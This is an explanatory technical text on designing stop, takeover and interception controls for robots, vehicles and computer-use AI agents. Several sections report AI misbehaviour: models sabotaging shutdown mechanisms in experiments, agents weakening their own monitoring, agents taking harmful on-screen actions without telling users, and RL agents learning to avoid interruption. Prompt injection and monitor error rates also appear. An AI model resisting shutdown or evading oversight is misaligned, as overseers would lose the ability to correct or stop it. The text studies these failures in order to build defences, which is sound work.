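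At 0.5 m/s, the hypothetical arm from earlier takes a quarter of a second and 6 centimetres to make a category 1 stop. In about the same time, an unpowered arm without brakes could drop 30 centimetres onto the counter. Many industrial arms therefore have brakes that lock when the power fails. But a category 1 stop relies on the controller to slow the arm, and the controller may be the part that has failed. A separate timer can guard against this by cutting the power after, say, half a second, whether or not the arm has stopped.

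### Controls that stop the machine when released

A machine with a *hold-to-run control* moves only while a person keeps the control pressed. Many lawnmowers have one on the handle. The machine stops if the supervisor faints or walks away, and the supervisor can also stop it faster because their hand is already on the control.

Startled people sometimes grip harder instead of letting go, so handheld controls for industrial robots often have a three-position switch. Pressing it halfway lets the robot move, and releasing it or squeezing it fully stops the robot.

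Hold-to-run controls, which let a machine move only while someone presses a switch, work well for short, risky jobs such as guiding a robot arm past someone's face. They don't suit an eight-hour shift, because nobody can hold a switch that long and people told to try will be tempted to tape it down. A pressed switch also doesn't prove that anyone is watching. The operator in the Tempe crash could have held one down while looking at a television programme.

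### When cutting the power makes things worse

A *safe state* is a condition that people can bring a system to and leave it in without further harm. For a table saw, this means being switched off. In the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), the safety engineer John McDermid separates systems that can be made safe by switching them off from those that have to keep operating until they reach a state of minimum risk. A self-driving car may need a few tens of seconds to pull over, and a ship may need several days to reach port, unless it can stay where it is and wait for rescue.

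McDermid considers safety hardest to demonstrate for systems that must keep operating. Their developers have to show that the system will still work safely after part of it, possibly the AI itself, has failed.

A walking robot is in this position, though only for a few seconds. If a 60-kilogram robot falls and its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 470 joules, nearly 1,800 times the 0.265-joule limit that Römer and colleagues set for hitting a free hand. Only part of that energy would go into anyone the robot landed on, but a category 0 stop next to a toddler could still be more dangerous than the fault that prompted it.

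Stopping a robot safely is hard when it has to balance, as the Oregon company Agility Robotics found in early deployments of its humanoid, Digit. The company's *Built for the Real World* recounts that the third-generation Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit would fall if communication between the two failed. Cutting the power when a signal is lost is good practice in a fixed machine, because a broken cable then can't disable the stop, but the same rule makes a balancing robot fall when its radio link fails.

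Later versions of Digit gained a category 1 stop, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. This keeps the motors powered while the robot slows down. A two-legged robot must also reach a posture it can hold without power before the power goes off. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Digit 5, which Agility launched in September 2026, can sit down as well as stop when people come near. It also uses lights and sounds to warn people that it is about to move.

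Agility's earlier Digit robots had to work behind barriers. Digit 5 is meant to work without them, but that doesn't mean it is certified to do so. Agility's chief executive told ITPro, in *Can robots work safely alongside humans?*, that no humanoid was certified to operate outside a protected area, and blamed both the technology and regulators.

One reason is that the relevant standard doesn't exist yet. ISO, the international standards body, said in its proposal for one that the rules for driverless trucks exclude balancing robots and the rules for industrial robots don't address the risks of moving around. The planned standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO 25785-1), covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". In mid-2026 it was still a committee draft, an early stage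 at which the requirements can change a good deal.

Even when finished, the humanoid standard will cover only workplaces that keep the public out. The nearest equivalent for homes is ISO 13482, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. It revises a 2014 standard, and the revision had reached its final draft by mid-2026. Until the humanoid standard is published, someone judging a humanoid can't rely on a certificate to show that it stops safely, but they can ask the maker to cut the power, break the radio link and press the stop button while the robot is in mid-stride with a full load, and watch what it does each time.

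### Handing a moving car back to its driver

A car that cuts its power in the fast lane can no longer steer out of it. Even a controlled stop there is dangerous, because a following driver may not see a car standing just beyond a bend in time to stop. At 130 km/h, a driver who takes 2.7 seconds to respond and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 206 metres.

No place to stop on a motorway is entirely safe, so engineers speak of a *minimal risk condition* for cars. The hard shoulder is usually better than the slow lane, which is better than the fast lane. The best available place to stop depends on the fault, because a car that can no longer detect what is to its right shouldn't change lanes to the right.

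UN Regulation 157, which sets international rules for automated lane keeping, specifies what happens when such a system reaches its limits. The car first issues a *transition demand*, a request for the driver to take over, and keeps driving while it waits. It escalates the demand if the driver doesn't respond. If nobody has taken over after at least ten seconds, the car may begin a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, in which it turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². After a severe failure, it may begin the manoeuvre immediately.

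The original regulation applied up to 60 km/h and kept the car in its lane during the manoeuvre. Amendments that took effect in 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres during the ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking at the maximum rate. The automation therefore has to keep the car safe for at least 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre after it first signals the driver to take over.

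That allowance is generous compared with the average takeover time, but the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent. Under Regulation 157, the car would already be stopping by then, so the rule, unlike the design of the Tempe car, doesn't depend on the driver responding promptly.

The ten seconds are useful only if the car detects in time that it is reaching its limits. It can predict the end of a motorway from a map and issue a transition demand early, but it can't issue one for a pedestrian it has failed to detect.

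### Helping a hurried person take over

Quick takeovers tend to be rough, so the machine should steady itself as much as possible before the person's commands take effect. On a robot carrying a pan of hot soup, a single button could bring the arm gently to rest while the gripper keeps hold of the pan. Control would then pass to the supervisor, who could decide what to do with the soup without also having to decide how to stop the robot.

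If the danger leaves no time for that, the person's controls should at least start from what the machine is already doing. Suppose the arm is moving at 0.3 m/s and the supervisor picks up a joystick whose centre position means "stand still". If control passes instantly, the arm stops abruptly and the soup spills. Fading from the old command to the new one over half a second limits the deceleration to 0.6 m/s². Control engineers call a changeover without a jolt *bumpless transfer*.

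The safety filter should normally stay on too. It can stop a panicking supervisor from driving the arm into a wall as readily as it can stop the AI. But the filter may be at fault, for example if it blocks the arm from moving off someone's trapped hand. The supervisor then needs a separate, deliberate way to bypass it, with the arm limited to low speed and force.

The supervisor and the AI also both have to know who is in control. If the supervisor thinks the AI is still holding a pan after it has let go, the pan falls. A clear light or tone at the moment of transfer helps, as does a rule that the AI never takes back control without the supervisor's agreement.

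McDermid adds that a person who overrides an automated system needs time, skill and knowledge, and that the knowledge should come from a source other than the system. If a kitchen robot fails to detect a toddler, a supervisor who sees only the robot's map of the room will miss the child too, but an ordinary camera pointed at the room would let them see the child.

### A pause that people are willing to use

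People who have an emergency stop may be reluctant to press it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, a chapter by Herrmann posted in July 2026, argues that stopping a process completely can cause a costly interruption and an awkward restart, so people tend to let it run or find unofficial workarounds. Herrmann wants systems to offer a third option, a brief intervention after which the automation carries on.

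The simplest intervention is to pause and resume. For example, a driver whose car is parking itself could halt it until a group of approaching preschool children has passed. More demanding interventions let the driver steer for a while, or temporarily tell the car to keep further from obstacles. Herrmann ranks six levels of intervention by how much planning they require, with the highest affecting several automated processes at once.

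His reasoning can be put as a simple inequality. If $p$ is the chance that the trouble is real, $H$ the harm that stopping would prevent and $C$ the cost of stopping, it is worth stopping when

$$p > \frac{C}{H}.$$

Suppose a glass worth $20 is near the edge of the counter. If an emergency stop costs $5 in lost time, the supervisor should wait until there is a 25% chance that the robot will knock the glass off. If a pause costs five cents, a 0.25% chance is enough. Few supervisors would calculate this, but anyone who has restarted the robot three times that morning will wait until they are surer. This lengthens the deciding stage of intervention latency, so a cheap pause could save seconds as well as effort.

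Herrmann derived his levels by analysis, not experiment, and he gives no figures for how often people avoid emergency stops. People are also held back by more than what they would lose by stopping, since they have to notice the button and feel that using it is their job. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026, and his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button beside them, although they would have lost nothing by stopping the escalator. An employee finally stopped it, and the man died ten days later.

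Herrmann gives the example of some truck drivers who switch off their automatic brake assistant near motorway entrances, where cars pulling in can trigger unwanted braking, and then forget to switch it back on. A button that suspended the assistant for a short, fixed time would remove the need to remember.

A robot arm should not restart on a timer the way the brake assistant does. The truck becomes safer when the assistant comes back on, but an arm that starts moving again may hit the supervisor who reached in to rescue the glass. A sensible rule is to let protection resume by itself but require a person's permission for movement. Machine-safety rules already have a similar requirement that releasing an emergency stop button must not by itself restart the machine.

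The system also has to take new observations before it resumes. A robot that pauses halfway through a chunk of commands and then carries out the rest would be acting on what it observed in the kitchen before the pause. It should discard the old commands and compute new ones, just as a router should discard queued orders and check current prices.

Herrmann wants systems to record interventions because frequent pauses can show where a system needs adjusting. If drivers suspend the brake assistant at every motorway entrance, he suggests, someone should change its settings there. The records would also show whether supervisors had begun to pause the robot out of habit, which would delay its work and suggest that they no longer trusted it.

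### Why the stop has to work outside the AI

Stopping an AI by sending it a message only works if the AI reads the message and acts on it. The most common reason it might not is that it is slow or has crashed. Large models can take seconds to respond, and a crashed model won't respond at all. The stop button should therefore act on something that doesn't depend on the model responding, such as the controller that drives the motors or the connection that carries orders to an exchange.

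Perez explains the distinction in terms of what a model can do by itself. A model that "sends" an email only produces a request, and a conventional program that holds the account sends the email. Revoking the program's password or closing its connection stops the emails, whatever the model produces next.

The model might also resist being stopped. Perez reviews experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models and found that some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Explicitly telling the models to allow shutdown didn't reliably prevent this. Most of the models were more likely to resist when this instruction was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions and takes priority over the user's.

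These results show that models can resist shutdown, but not that they commonly do, because the scenarios were artificial and models often suspect that they are being tested. Perez also cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations in which models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time. That is still far too high for a design in which stopping the model depends on its cooperation. The problem also occurs outside experiments. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to oversee them.

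A walking robot complicates the principle, because something has to keep it upright until it sits down. In a robot like Figure's, the stop can bypass the slow layer that sets goals and the layer that chooses movements, but it still needs the layer that handles balance. A separate safety controller could send that layer a fixed command to crouch and sit, then cut the power once the robot is down or when a timer runs out. Neither bypassed layer should have permission to change the command, the timer or the wiring.

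Systems that run in many places need more than one stop control. An AI agent may have started other agents or scheduled jobs on a rented server, and these can keep running after someone closes the agent's window. A trading firm has the same problem with orders that have already reached an exchange. Before relying on a stop control, the designer should list everything that could still act after it is used and work out how to stop each one.

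A stop can also be too easy to use. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger changed his display name to the owner's. Anyone in a kitchen should be able to halt the robot there, but a system should verify who sent a remote stop command. The command should also only stop the system, so that an impostor can cause a delay but can't delete anything.

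### Whether interruptions teach the AI to avoid them

If a system keeps learning while people use it, their interruptions can change what it learns. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) illustrates this with a warehouse robot trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. The robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. But half the time it rains, and a person has to switch the robot off and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. A different robot might learn to disable its stop button.

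Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if, despite interruptions, it learns to behave as though nobody would interrupt it again. It should neither avoid interruptions nor seek them. They first have the interruption override the agent's actions, so that when the agent is made to stand still, it treats this as its own choice. Whether this removes the bias toward avoiding or seeking interruptions depends on the learning algorithm.

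They compare two classic algorithms. Both keep an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of the present and future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}}).$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning uses the best action available in the new state, while Sarsa uses the action the agent takes next, even if an interruption forces it.

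Suppose stepping outside earns nothing itself, carrying a box from there is worth 1, standing still under interruption is worth 0, sorting is worth 0.6, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Q-learning's target for stepping outside is 0.9 whether or not someone then interrupts the robot. Sarsa's target is 0.9 on dry days and 0 on wet ones, or 0.45 on average. The Q-learning robot therefore keeps going outside, while the Sarsa robot stays in to sort.

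Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change, in which it updates its estimate using the action the agent would have chosen instead of the one the interruption imposed. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents that learn together.

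The result is less reassuring for today's large models. Developers often train them with *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust the model's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods of this kind could easily be made safely interruptible. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), policy-gradient methods are not safely interruptible by default, but a simple modification sometimes fixes this.

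The proofs also assume a stop that doesn't always work. The agent has to keep exploring to learn, so at each step of an interruption it obeys only with a probability $\theta$, which rises towards 1 over time. In one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow, $\theta = 1 - c/\ln t$ after $t$ steps, where $c$ is at most 1. With $c = 1$, a robot arm that issued 200 commands a second would reach a million steps after 83 minutes, and $\theta$ would be about 0.93. During a stop, it could still issue about 14 commands a second of its own choosing, even if someone's hand were in its way. A smaller $c$ makes the agent ignore the stop less often but gives it fewer chances to learn.

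A real machine needs a stop that works every time, even if this impairs its learning somewhat. The simplest way to limit that effect is to keep the model fixed while it is in use and let developers decide what it learns from the records. But Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting every interrupted run is likely to introduce a bias of its own. For example, if supervisors mostly interrupt a robot when children are near, few of the remaining runs would include children.

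Most of the robot models described earlier learn by imitating people, not by earning rewards, so they don't have this incentive. Safe interruptibility also assumes that the designer has chosen the right reward. It deals only with what an agent learns from being interrupted, so an external stop is needed for an agent that resists being stopped for some other reason.

### Who may order a halt, and who answers for it

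The EU's AI Act is the best-known law requiring that AI systems can be stopped. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". This is better than only requiring an off switch, because it rules out stops that cause harm, such as a humanoid robot collapsing onto a child. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a risk.

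These duties don't apply yet. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the EU has delayed the obligations for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Many AI agents may also fall outside the high-risk category.

The Singapore consensus report, non-binding guidance produced in 2026 by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, says that operators should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point. The mechanisms for doing this should sit outside the agent's reasoning, and the agent should not be able to tamper with them. The report also recommends a range of responses, from slowing the agent down to shutting it off, so that supervisors can respond in proportion to their concern. It says that whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs should be responsible for undoing the agent's effects.

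Perez criticizes such rules for describing a stop button but not the institutional arrangements for using it. Of the 40 AI governance instruments he surveyed, only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve, or when the system may start again. The table compares the three sources.

| Question | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Singapore report | Perez |
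|---|---|---|---|
| What must be possible? | A halt in a safe state | Pausing, redirecting, stopping and reversing | A stop at each point where someone could halt the system |
| Who may order it? | Not specified | Human operators | The law should say, and public authorities should have emergency powers over infrastructure |
| On what grounds? | Reason to consider that there is a risk | Thresholds set by the organisation using the agent | Evidence that authorities and independent evaluators have a right to see |
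| Who answers for a late or wrong stop? | Not specified | Methods for assigning responsibility are still immature | The law should settle this in advance |

Perez had two language models from different companies classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm to see how often the systems were stopped. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but missing, the usual reason in cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring was that somebody could have intervened but had no clear authority to do so. For robots, vehicles and autonomous agents, it was usually that there was no means of stopping them. The 80% figure probably overstates how often stops are missing, because a stop that prevents harm is unlikely to be recorded in a database of harmful incidents.

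For continuous control, building a stop that works comes first, but people also need the authority to use it quickly. Knight Capital had no rule for when to disconnect its router. A usable rule would set a trigger that needs no diagnosis, such as a gross position above $2 million, and would let anyone on the trading desk disconnect the router without asking permission. Knight would have taken on about $150 million in additional positions for every minute spent looking for a manager.

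A rule like that will produce some wrong stops, and if a firm punishes staff for them, staff will soon hesitate. But wrong stops can do harm. Perez points out that pressing an escalator's stop button without cause may injure the people riding it. It makes sense to let anyone stop a machine that halts harmlessly, and to reserve dangerous stops, such as cutting a walking robot's power, for trained people or an automatic system.

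Responsibility for a late stop is harder to assign. The person with the button is the easiest to blame, and Perez borrows the term "liability sponge" for someone who takes the blame without having had real control. The time test is a fairer starting point. If the fault left 1.5 seconds to respond and the slowest supervisors need eight, the designer chose a safeguard that could not work, and the supervisor should not be blamed for its failure. A supervisor who was asleep when the fault left a minute to respond bears some of the responsibility, along with whoever arranged a job in which falling asleep was likely.

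Someone who is not under pressure to get the work done should decide whether to restart the system. If a robot has nearly scalded a child, for example, that person should know what caused the fault before the robot moves again, or at least have tightened its operating limits enough that the same fault could not hurt anyone. They also need the logs from before the stop, so pressing the stop button must not erase them.

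## Overseeing an AI that moves a cursor

A cursor is easier to stop than a robot but harder to keep within safe limits. Its speed and the distance it moves are poor measures of danger, because it does harm only through the software it operates. The same command to move two centimetres and click could scroll a page or send $4,000 to the wrong account.

The same button can have different effects. On a travel site, "Continue" might buy a train ticket, or a ticket plus insurance if the site has already ticked the insurance box. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) describes a defence against deceptive web pages. The defence holds the agent's proposed action, checks whether anything on the page would produce a result the user didn't authorise, and corrects that part of the page before releasing the action.

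A limit on pointer speed gives little protection by itself. If the pointer takes two seconds to reach Send instead of 0.2, the email goes out 1.8 seconds later. If the agent uses a keyboard shortcut, the limit has no effect. Limiting the rate of clicks with a token bucket could stop a flood of emails, but it wouldn't stop a single email addressed to the wrong person.

### Restricting accounts and applications

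The most dependable way to stop an agent from making payments is to give it an account that can't pay. Similarly, its email account might let it save drafts but not send them. The bank or mail server enforces the limit, so no person or program has to recognise a dangerous click.

Windows can restrict access to files in this way. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a workspace in which each agent has its own Windows account and desktop session. With the user's permission, the agent can read and write six common folders, including Documents and Desktop. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) points out that the separate account also distinguishes the agent's actions from the user's. This helps if someone later has to work out what happened. But the folders hold the user's real files, so the agent could still overwrite the only copy of a thesis.

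Permission by application is less precise. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, Claude asks the user to approve each application once per session. If Claude needs Finder, the Mac's file manager, the user sees a warning that Finder "can read or write any file". A user who approves Finder so that Claude can move a holiday photo into an album also lets it move a salary spreadsheet into a shared folder.

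An agent can also do harm with the ordinary features of an approved application. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) lists unintended behaviours of computer-use agents, including sending sensitive data to the wrong recipient through an application's sharing or syncing features. One application can also open another. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* warns that a link Claude clicks in an email program may open in Chrome even if the user hasn't approved Chrome.

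### Intercepting consequential events

Within the approved applications, a designer can single out the few events that matter most, such as send, pay and delete. A program between the agent and the operating system can then handle the agent's input like this:

1. It lets pointer movements through.
2. When the agent presses or releases a mouse button, or presses a key such as Enter, the program identifies what that would activate. It can read the labels that applications supply for screen readers, or use an image model where there are none.
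3. If the result is on the list of consequential events, the program holds the event and freezes the agent's other input.
4. It describes the result to the user in plain terms, such as "Send this email to Dana Ruiz, with budget.pdf attached".
5. If the user agrees, it checks that the window hasn't changed and releases the event. If the user refuses or doesn't answer, it discards the event.

This restores an approval gate within the continuous stream of actions. If FDM-1 tries to send two emails in a minute, the user gets two approval requests instead of 1,800, and both emails are already written and can safely wait.

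*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested a similar gate on agents that a user had falsely accused of a mistake. Such agents often undo their correct work. The gate held back irreversible actions until the agent cited new evidence or the user confirmed a second time, which cut the rate of over-correction from 41.9% to 11.9%. These agents acted through tool calls, so the gate could identify the destructive ones. A gate on mouse events must first infer which actions are destructive, and will sometimes get it wrong.

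The program should decide when to ask, independently of the model that moves the cursor. *SEAM* (2026) gave agents tasks whose harm was apparent only from what was on the screen. In three configurations, the agents carried out the harmful action without telling the user in 76.7%, 50.3% and 14.5% of runs, and carried it out but told the user in under 2%. Most had reached the page with the decisive fact, so showing a model the evidence doesn't ensure that it will stop and ask.

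The user may also not know the decisive fact if it is in another window. When the researchers put that fact in a separate email, two of the configurations opened the email in 0% and 6% of runs and took the harmful action in more than 90%. A confirmation that shows only the Send button would leave the user equally uninformed.

### Where interception fails

An overseer can intercept a harmful action only if the harm happens at an identifiable moment, and in some software it doesn't. An online document with autosave has no Save event to hold, because it stores each change as the agent types it. Colleagues may see a paragraph vanish immediately. The agent could edit a copy instead, or the user could rely on the document's version history.

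When an agent drags a file, releasing the mouse button looks the same whether the file lands in a private folder or a public one, so the interceptor has to remember what the agent picked up and identify what is under the pointer. Some drags also take effect before the release. For example, dragging a slider that controls a heating system may change the temperature several times along the way.

*ShowUI-π* (2025) points out that existing tests of computer-use agents reduce a drag to its start and end points, and so leave out these intermediate changes. *Learn from Move* (2026) splits a drag into a press, separate movements and a release, and gives the model a new view of the screen after each. An interceptor could wait at any of these points, although the extra views take time.

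In a fast game, nearly every click has consequences, and the game continues while the user reads a request for approval. Games also tend to draw their own buttons, without labels for screen readers. It makes more sense to let the agent play freely and intercept only real-money purchases.

Clicks in unfamiliar software are hard to judge because the same word can mean different things in different programs, and some buttons have only an icon. "Post" publishes a message in a social media application but records a transaction in an accounting program. A cautious interceptor would hold every click in a new program until someone had sorted its buttons into harmless and consequential, which would produce a lot of questions at first.

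Asking a person to approve too many actions can weaken their oversight. In a study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that their oversight of agents often lapsed without their noticing. The study is too small to show how many requests are too many, but someone who has just approved 40 harmless clicks probably won't read the next request carefully.

### Slowing the agent and giving the user's mouse priority

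Slowing the agent near a consequential button helps only if someone is watching and the delay is long enough. The 2.4-second average for drivers without an alert equals 72 frames at 30 frames per second. Delaying the action after the click is often better than slowing the cursor beforehand, because it also works for keyboard shortcuts. Some email services hold each outgoing message for several seconds so the sender can cancel it.

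A user who notices trouble will probably grab the mouse, so the agent's input should stop as soon as the user moves it. Otherwise, the user might try to click Cancel just as the agent moves the same pointer onto Send. The operating system can usually distinguish input from a physical mouse from input generated by a program. The software should ignore tiny movements, such as those from a bumped desk, and keep the agent paused until the user tells it to resume.

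Grabbing the mouse is a less useful way to stop some newer products. On recent Macs, Claude works in background windows, doesn't move the user's pointer, and generally waits while the user is typing. MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature* describes Codex, an OpenAI application, as having its own virtual cursor on the Mac. On Windows, Codex moves the user's pointer, according to The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex’s Computer Use* (2026).

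A separate cursor lets the user and the agent work at the same time, but moving the mouse may no longer interrupt the agent, so the user needs to know another way to stop it. When Claude runs from the command line, pressing Esc in any application stops it.

OpenAI's *Computer Use* explains that Codex can, with permission, temporarily unlock a locked Mac to carry out a task. If Codex detects local keyboard or pointer input, it locks the Mac again and can't unlock it until the user unlocks it manually.

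### Running the agent in a machine that can be restored

If the agent works in a virtual machine, an operator can save a snapshot and return to it after a mistake. Standard Intelligence uses snapshots to test FDM-1 on 80,000 virtual machines, starting thousands of trials from the same state. But copying a machine during everyday work can be slow. *TClone* (2026) timed an agent that cloned its workspace as it worked. With two standard tools, cloning took so long that running the AI model accounted for less than half of the total time.

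Restoring the machine also doesn't reverse what the agent did outside it. *Planarian* (2026) describes snapshots that cover remote data as well as local files, so a rollback can undo a database change along with a new file. But *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability it examined, and that undoing external effects such as payments was rarer still. *PrecogUI* (2026) describes an agent that can recover from mistakes, but its tests exclude purchases and messages, for which the paper recommends explicit user confirmation.

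*Task-State Governance* (2026) divides an agent's actions into three groups:

- *Reversible* actions leave no trace once undone, such as ticking a box on a form that nobody has submitted.
- *Compensatable* actions have lasting effects that another action can offset, such as sending a correction after a mistaken notification.
- *Irreversible* actions can't be undone, such as deleting an account's archives or completing a payment.

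The paper's design marks the effects that an undo button can't reverse, so that users don't wrongly believe everything is back as it was.

A copy of the machine is most useful if it stays disconnected from email, shared folders and payments until the user has reviewed the changes. For example, an agent could reorganise 300 files in the copy, and the user could approve the list of moves before the software applies them to the real machine. A disconnected copy doesn't suit tasks that need a live connection, such as booking a restaurant table.

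### Operator's safeguards and test results

OpenAI published measurements for several of these controls in Operator, a web-browsing agent it released in January 2025 and has since discontinued. Operator worked from screenshots of a browser on a remote computer. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that without safeguards, the model made 13 errors in 100 typical tasks. Eight were easy to reverse within a few minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

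As the main remedy, OpenAI trained the model to ask for confirmation before actions such as making a purchase or sending an email. On a test set of 607 tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%, which is plausible only if users nearly always spot the mistake when asked. Suppose all five serious errors needed a confirmation. Then 0.4 errors per 100 tasks would get through if users caught every error they were asked about, and 2.7 would if they caught only half.

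On sensitive sites such as email, Operator used *watch mode*, which paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the page. This checked that someone was present, but not that they were paying attention. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes a *takeover mode*, in which the user controlled the browser to enter passwords or payment details and Operator took no screenshots. Users could also take over at any other time.

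A separate *monitor* paused the task if it detected signs of a prompt injection, which is an instruction that an attacker places in web content to redirect an agent. This was necessary because the model itself was still susceptible in 23% of 31 test scenarios. In another test, the monitor missed one of 77 attempted attacks and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens, or about one in 300.

That false alarm rate is tolerable for an agent that takes a screenshot every few seconds. A monitor checking 30 frames a second would raise about six false alarms a minute, though they would come in clusters because neighbouring frames look alike. A monitor for continuous control might therefore check only when the screen changes substantially or the agent is about to click.

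### What the products of late 2026 do

OpenAI replaced Operator with ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent as well. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* now directs users to ChatGPT Work, which has its own browser in the cloud. Watch mode paused Operator when the user left, but OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says users can close their computer while the agent keeps working. The agent pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation.

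Anthropic has replaced much of the human approval of its browser agent's actions with automatic checks. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced in August 2026 that a classifier now compares each action with the user's request before the action runs. Users can still choose to approve actions themselves. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits purchases and permanent deletions in every mode.

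Google also uses a second model, described in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), to check each action the agent proposes. This model can veto the action. It sees a description of the action but not the web page, so malicious text on the page can't reach it directly. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists the steps that still involve the user.

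Microsoft is previewing a feature for businesses that build their own agents. It emails a reviewer when an agent needs confirmation and stops the run if nobody replies in time. Microsoft also lets these businesses list the websites and applications an agent may use, and the run stops if the agent tries to use any others.

| Product | What the person approves or sets beforehand | What the person confirms or does during the task |
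|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Work's cloud browser | Each new website, by default | Payments, bookings and other commitments that are hard to reverse |
| Claude in Chrome, automatic mode | The permission mode | Granting authorisations, changing permissions and entering sensitive data |
| Gemini in Chrome | The plan for the task | Sending messages, submitting forms, changing data, finalising payments and creating accounts |
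| Microsoft Copilot Studio | The permitted websites and applications | Whatever the agent refers to the reviewer |

An early approval doesn't always cover later steps. In the ChatGPT desktop app, a website can offer tools to the agent. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* says ChatGPT asks for approval immediately before it sends sensitive information, even if the user has already approved the site or the task. An interceptor would also ask at that point.

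Anthropic's tests show that automatic checks can work well against attackers. Without extra safeguards, 3.8% of professional testers' attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded. With the safeguards, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. But these results don't show how many ordinary mistakes get through. If an agent picks the wrong Dana from an address book, for example, the classifier may miss the error because the email looks like exactly what the user requested.

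Takeover and stop controls also need testing. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that the reviewer sometimes couldn't take over when the agent asked, because the interface had frozen. If a user presses Stop in Chrome's side panel, Gemini Spark, Google's broader agent, may continue the task in a remote browser or with another tool. To cancel the task completely, the user has to press a separate Stop button in Spark's text box.

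### A file dragged towards a shared folder

Suppose a user asks an agent to move salaries.xlsx into the Archive folder, then looks away. The agent issues commands 30 times a second. It mistakes the neighbouring folder, Team, for Archive, and Team syncs to 14 colleagues' computers. The file is 900 pixels from Team, and the pointer moves 30 pixels a frame. The sync times below are assumptions.

| Frame | Time | What happens without controls | What could stop or undo it |
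|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 s | The agent presses the mouse button on the file | The interceptor records which file the agent has picked up |
| 25 | 0.83 s | The pointer is 150 pixels from Team | The software slows the pointer |
| 30 | 1.0 s | The agent releases the button over Team | The interceptor holds the release, or the system refuses the move |
| 31 | 1.03 s | The file moves into Team | The user or the software moves it back |
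| 60 | 2 s | The file starts to upload | The user or the software pauses syncing |
| 150 | 5 s | Colleagues receive copies | Someone deletes the shared file and asks colleagues to delete any other copies |

If the software limits the pointer to 2 pixels a frame from frame 25, the agent releases the button at frame 100 instead of frame 30. An attentive user would have 2.5 seconds to react, barely more than the average driver needed without an alert. This user isn't looking at the screen or touching the mouse, so neither the extra time nor giving their mouse priority helps. Watch mode probably wouldn't trigger either, since one second without input is too short to count as inactivity.

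Interception works because it doesn't rely on the user noticing anything. At frame 30, the system holds back the release of the mouse button, freezes the pointer, plays a sound and displays the question "Move salaries.xlsx to Team, where 14 people can open it?" The file stays where it was while the system waits for an answer, even if that takes four minutes, or 7,200 frames.

If the user refuses, the software has to cancel the drag before releasing the mouse button, because releasing it would drop the file into Team. A stop button needs the same precaution. On many desktops, Esc cancels a drag, but Claude's command-line version intercepts that key press when it stops the agent, so the press would not reach the desktop and the software would have to cancel the drag separately.

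The interceptor might not recognise Team as a shared folder, but the operating system still blocks the move if the agent's account doesn't have permission to write there. Approving access one application at a time wouldn't help, because permission to use Finder covers both folders.

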